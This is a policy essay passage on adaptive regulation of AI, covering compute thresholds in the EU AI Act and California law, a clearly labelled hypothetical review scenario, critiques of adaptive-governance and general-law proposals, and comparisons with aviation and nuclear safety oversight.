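The operations used to develop a model have become harder to count. When lawmakers drafted the EU Act, the first stage of training accounted for 90–99% of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now do much more after that stage, and they also train models on the output of other models. If a company uses 2 × 10^26 operations on a large model and then trains a small one on its answers with 10^25, the small model benefits from the large model's operations, so the law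 has to specify whether they count toward the small model's total.

Regulators also depend on companies for the facts. *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Sacks, a former White House adviser, objected that the threshold would burden smaller developers because it was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 operations of leading models. Four days later, Kaplan's figures implied that the gap was less than tenfold for most of the year's Claude models. Sacks had overestimated how far the threshold was below leading models, though his concern about costs may still be right.

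#### How a reviewable rule would have responded

Suppose a law had taken effect in January 2026 with the same threshold of 10^26 but a provision for review. Developers must report the operations and test results of any model above 10^25. The regulator compares the models on a common scale of ability, such as the one Ho and colleagues built by combining many benchmarks. If a model below the line scores as high as the middle-ranked model above it, a review begins. The dates and scores here are invented:

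1. In March, a developer reports a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations that scores 155. The middle-ranked covered model scores 150.
2. Within 30 days, the regulator extends the law's duties to that model by a temporary order, which expires after six months.
3. An independent panel examines whether the model is an exception. By July, three more models have met the same condition, so the panel reports that the threshold no longer identifies the most capable models.
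4. In September, the regulator changes the definition to cover any model that exceeds 10^26 operations or scores at least 150. The duties of a covered developer stay the same.

Under a fixed rule, nobody would have had to report the first model, and the public would have learned of the problem in December from an article published voluntarily. As with the particles, the revised rule adds a new measure instead of only changing the number. It keeps the old measure because a developer could more easily make a model do badly on a test than hide a large training run.

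Existing laws include parts of this design. California's law requires a state department to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but the changes take effect only if the legislature adopts them. The EU Act lets the European Commission amend its threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, unless the Parliament or the member states object within a few months. The Commission can also designate an individual model below the threshold. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (Reuel and Undheim, 2024) is therefore mistaken when it criticises the Act for having no provision to revisit the threshold. However, the Act sets no date or measurement that would oblige the Commission to act.

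Companies have also proposed adaptive limits. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on "pretraining loss", a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers would not pass each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard. Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn much of their skill at science and programming. A developer could therefore improve a model a great deal without changing its loss.

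### The case for adaptive governance of AI, and its costs

Reuel and Undheim argue that lawmakers usually leave a law unchanged for five or ten years, while expert knowledge of generative AI can be out of date within months. The EU AI Act nearly became an example because the Commission's April 2021 proposal set tiers of risk based on how people would use a system, and general-purpose models did not fit any tier. Negotiators could add rules for these models only because the Act had not yet passed.

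Reuel and Undheim propose government committees of permanent officials and invited outside experts to lead scheduled revisions. The law would include a shorter procedure for adopting a committee's recommendations, and governments could start with a pilot covering a few rules. These suggestions are practical, but the wider framework is less so. It assigns eleven activities to five groups, from governments to ordinary citizens, and treats the groups as equally important. Reuel and Undheim also want governance to be fast while involving many more people, although they concede that mass deliberation is costly and can end in stalemate. They describe government as a convenor and not "the ultimate judge", but in aviation and nuclear power somebody has to make the final decision.

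#### Uncertainty and capture

A company may begin training a model in January and finish in June, after a rule's definition has changed. Reuel and Undheim recommend regular review dates, published reasons and transition periods in which both old and new rules are valid. These would help, but a six-month transition may last as long as the model is in use. A regulator could reduce the uncertainty more by changing which models a rule covers while keeping the duties that covered developers have already prepared for.

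Each review is also a chance to lobby. A large company can send lawyers and engineers every year, while a small charity may manage it only once. McCray and colleagues suspect that public-interest groups avoid reopening rules for this reason. Separating the assessment of evidence from the decision offers some protection, but much less if most of the experts work for the affected companies. Reuel and Undheim acknowledge the danger of capture and leave much of it unresolved.

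#### Harm that nobody can undo

Learning from mistakes works only if people survive them and can reverse them. Suppose a rule allows something with a 1% chance each year of an irreversible disaster, and the first review comes after five years. There is a 4.9% chance that the disaster happens before the review. If it does not, the reviewers will see a clean record and may conclude that the rule is safe. More frequent reviews do not help if there are no warning signs to find.

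For such harms, a regulator should start with a strict rule and relax it as evidence arrives, as test pilots gradually increase an aircraft's speed. The rule should also be easier to tighten than to loosen. Publishing a powerful model's parameters is a good candidate for this approach.

#### Leaving it to general law

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Gregory Dickinson argues against writing special rules for new technology. General laws on fraud, contracts and negligence already apply, and judges adapt them case by case. Special rules require lawmakers to guess where the technology is going, and they can lock in early designs and drive out small competitors. After Mississippi required social media platforms to verify users' ages, for example, the small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state. Agencies also find rule-making so slow and legally risky that they leave outdated rules in place.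 Dickinson wants legal change to be "rare, modest, and general".

The last complaint is partly an argument for adaptive rules, since these make revision a routine duty. But someone still has to do the revising, and the unfulfilled promises McCray describes suggest that Dickinson's pessimism is reasonable. The common law is also an adaptive system, revised through lawsuits. It works well when an identifiable person suffers a harm, can prove who caused it and can collect damages. If an AI agent helped cause an epidemic, investigators might never trace the epidemic to the agent, and no company could pay for the deaths. Dickinson's approach is more convincing for ordinary harms, such as a chatbot giving bad financial advice, than for the disasters that compute thresholds are meant to prevent.

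### Whether aviation and nuclear power already adapt

McCray and colleagues count aviation as planned adaptation even though it has no review cycle. The government keeps investigators ready before anyone knows what they will need to investigate. Congress made the NTSB fully independent in a law that took effect in 1975, after cargo doors failed on DC-10 aircraft and critics accused the manufacturer, the FAA and the White House of resisting the board's advice. The NTSB has since issued well over 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the responsible authorities have carried out more than 80% of them. The FAA also adapts its rules by writing special conditions for new designs and later adding them to the general code.

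British nuclear operators carry out a periodic safety review every ten years, comparing the whole plant with modern standards. International guidance lists 14 subjects for the review, including ageing equipment, natural hazards, staffing and lessons from other plants. The operator identifies where the plant falls short and must make every reasonably practicable improvement, so even a plant that met its original rules can need changes.

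The United States has no equivalent review and relies on continuous oversight. To impose a new requirement on an existing plant, the NRC must generally show that the safety gain is substantial and justifies the cost, unless the plant would otherwise lack adequate protection. This rule gives operators more certainty but makes old plants harder to improve.

These systems can act quickly in an emergency, but their permanent rules change slowly:

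| Action | What prompted it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| FAA grounds the 737 MAX | Second crash, March 2019 | 3 days |
| FAA clears the corrected aircraft to fly | Grounding | 20 months |
| NRC orders backup equipment for reactors | Fukushima, March 2011 | 1 year, with several more for plants to comply |
| EPA moves from the 10-micrometre limit to a fine-particle limit | Scheduled review and a lawsuit | 10 years |
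| British operator reviews a whole plant | Schedule | Every 10 years |

Traditional and adaptive regulation therefore differ mostly in speed. A ten-year review suits a reactor because its concrete and fuel change little in that time and the physics stays the same. Even if a compute threshold were reviewed every two years, efficiency would increase 36-fold between reviews at the rate Ho and colleagues estimate. An AI regulator could copy the temporary powers in the first row more easily than the review cycles in the last two rows. With those powers, it could restrict a model within days on early evidence and take months to decide on a permanent rule.
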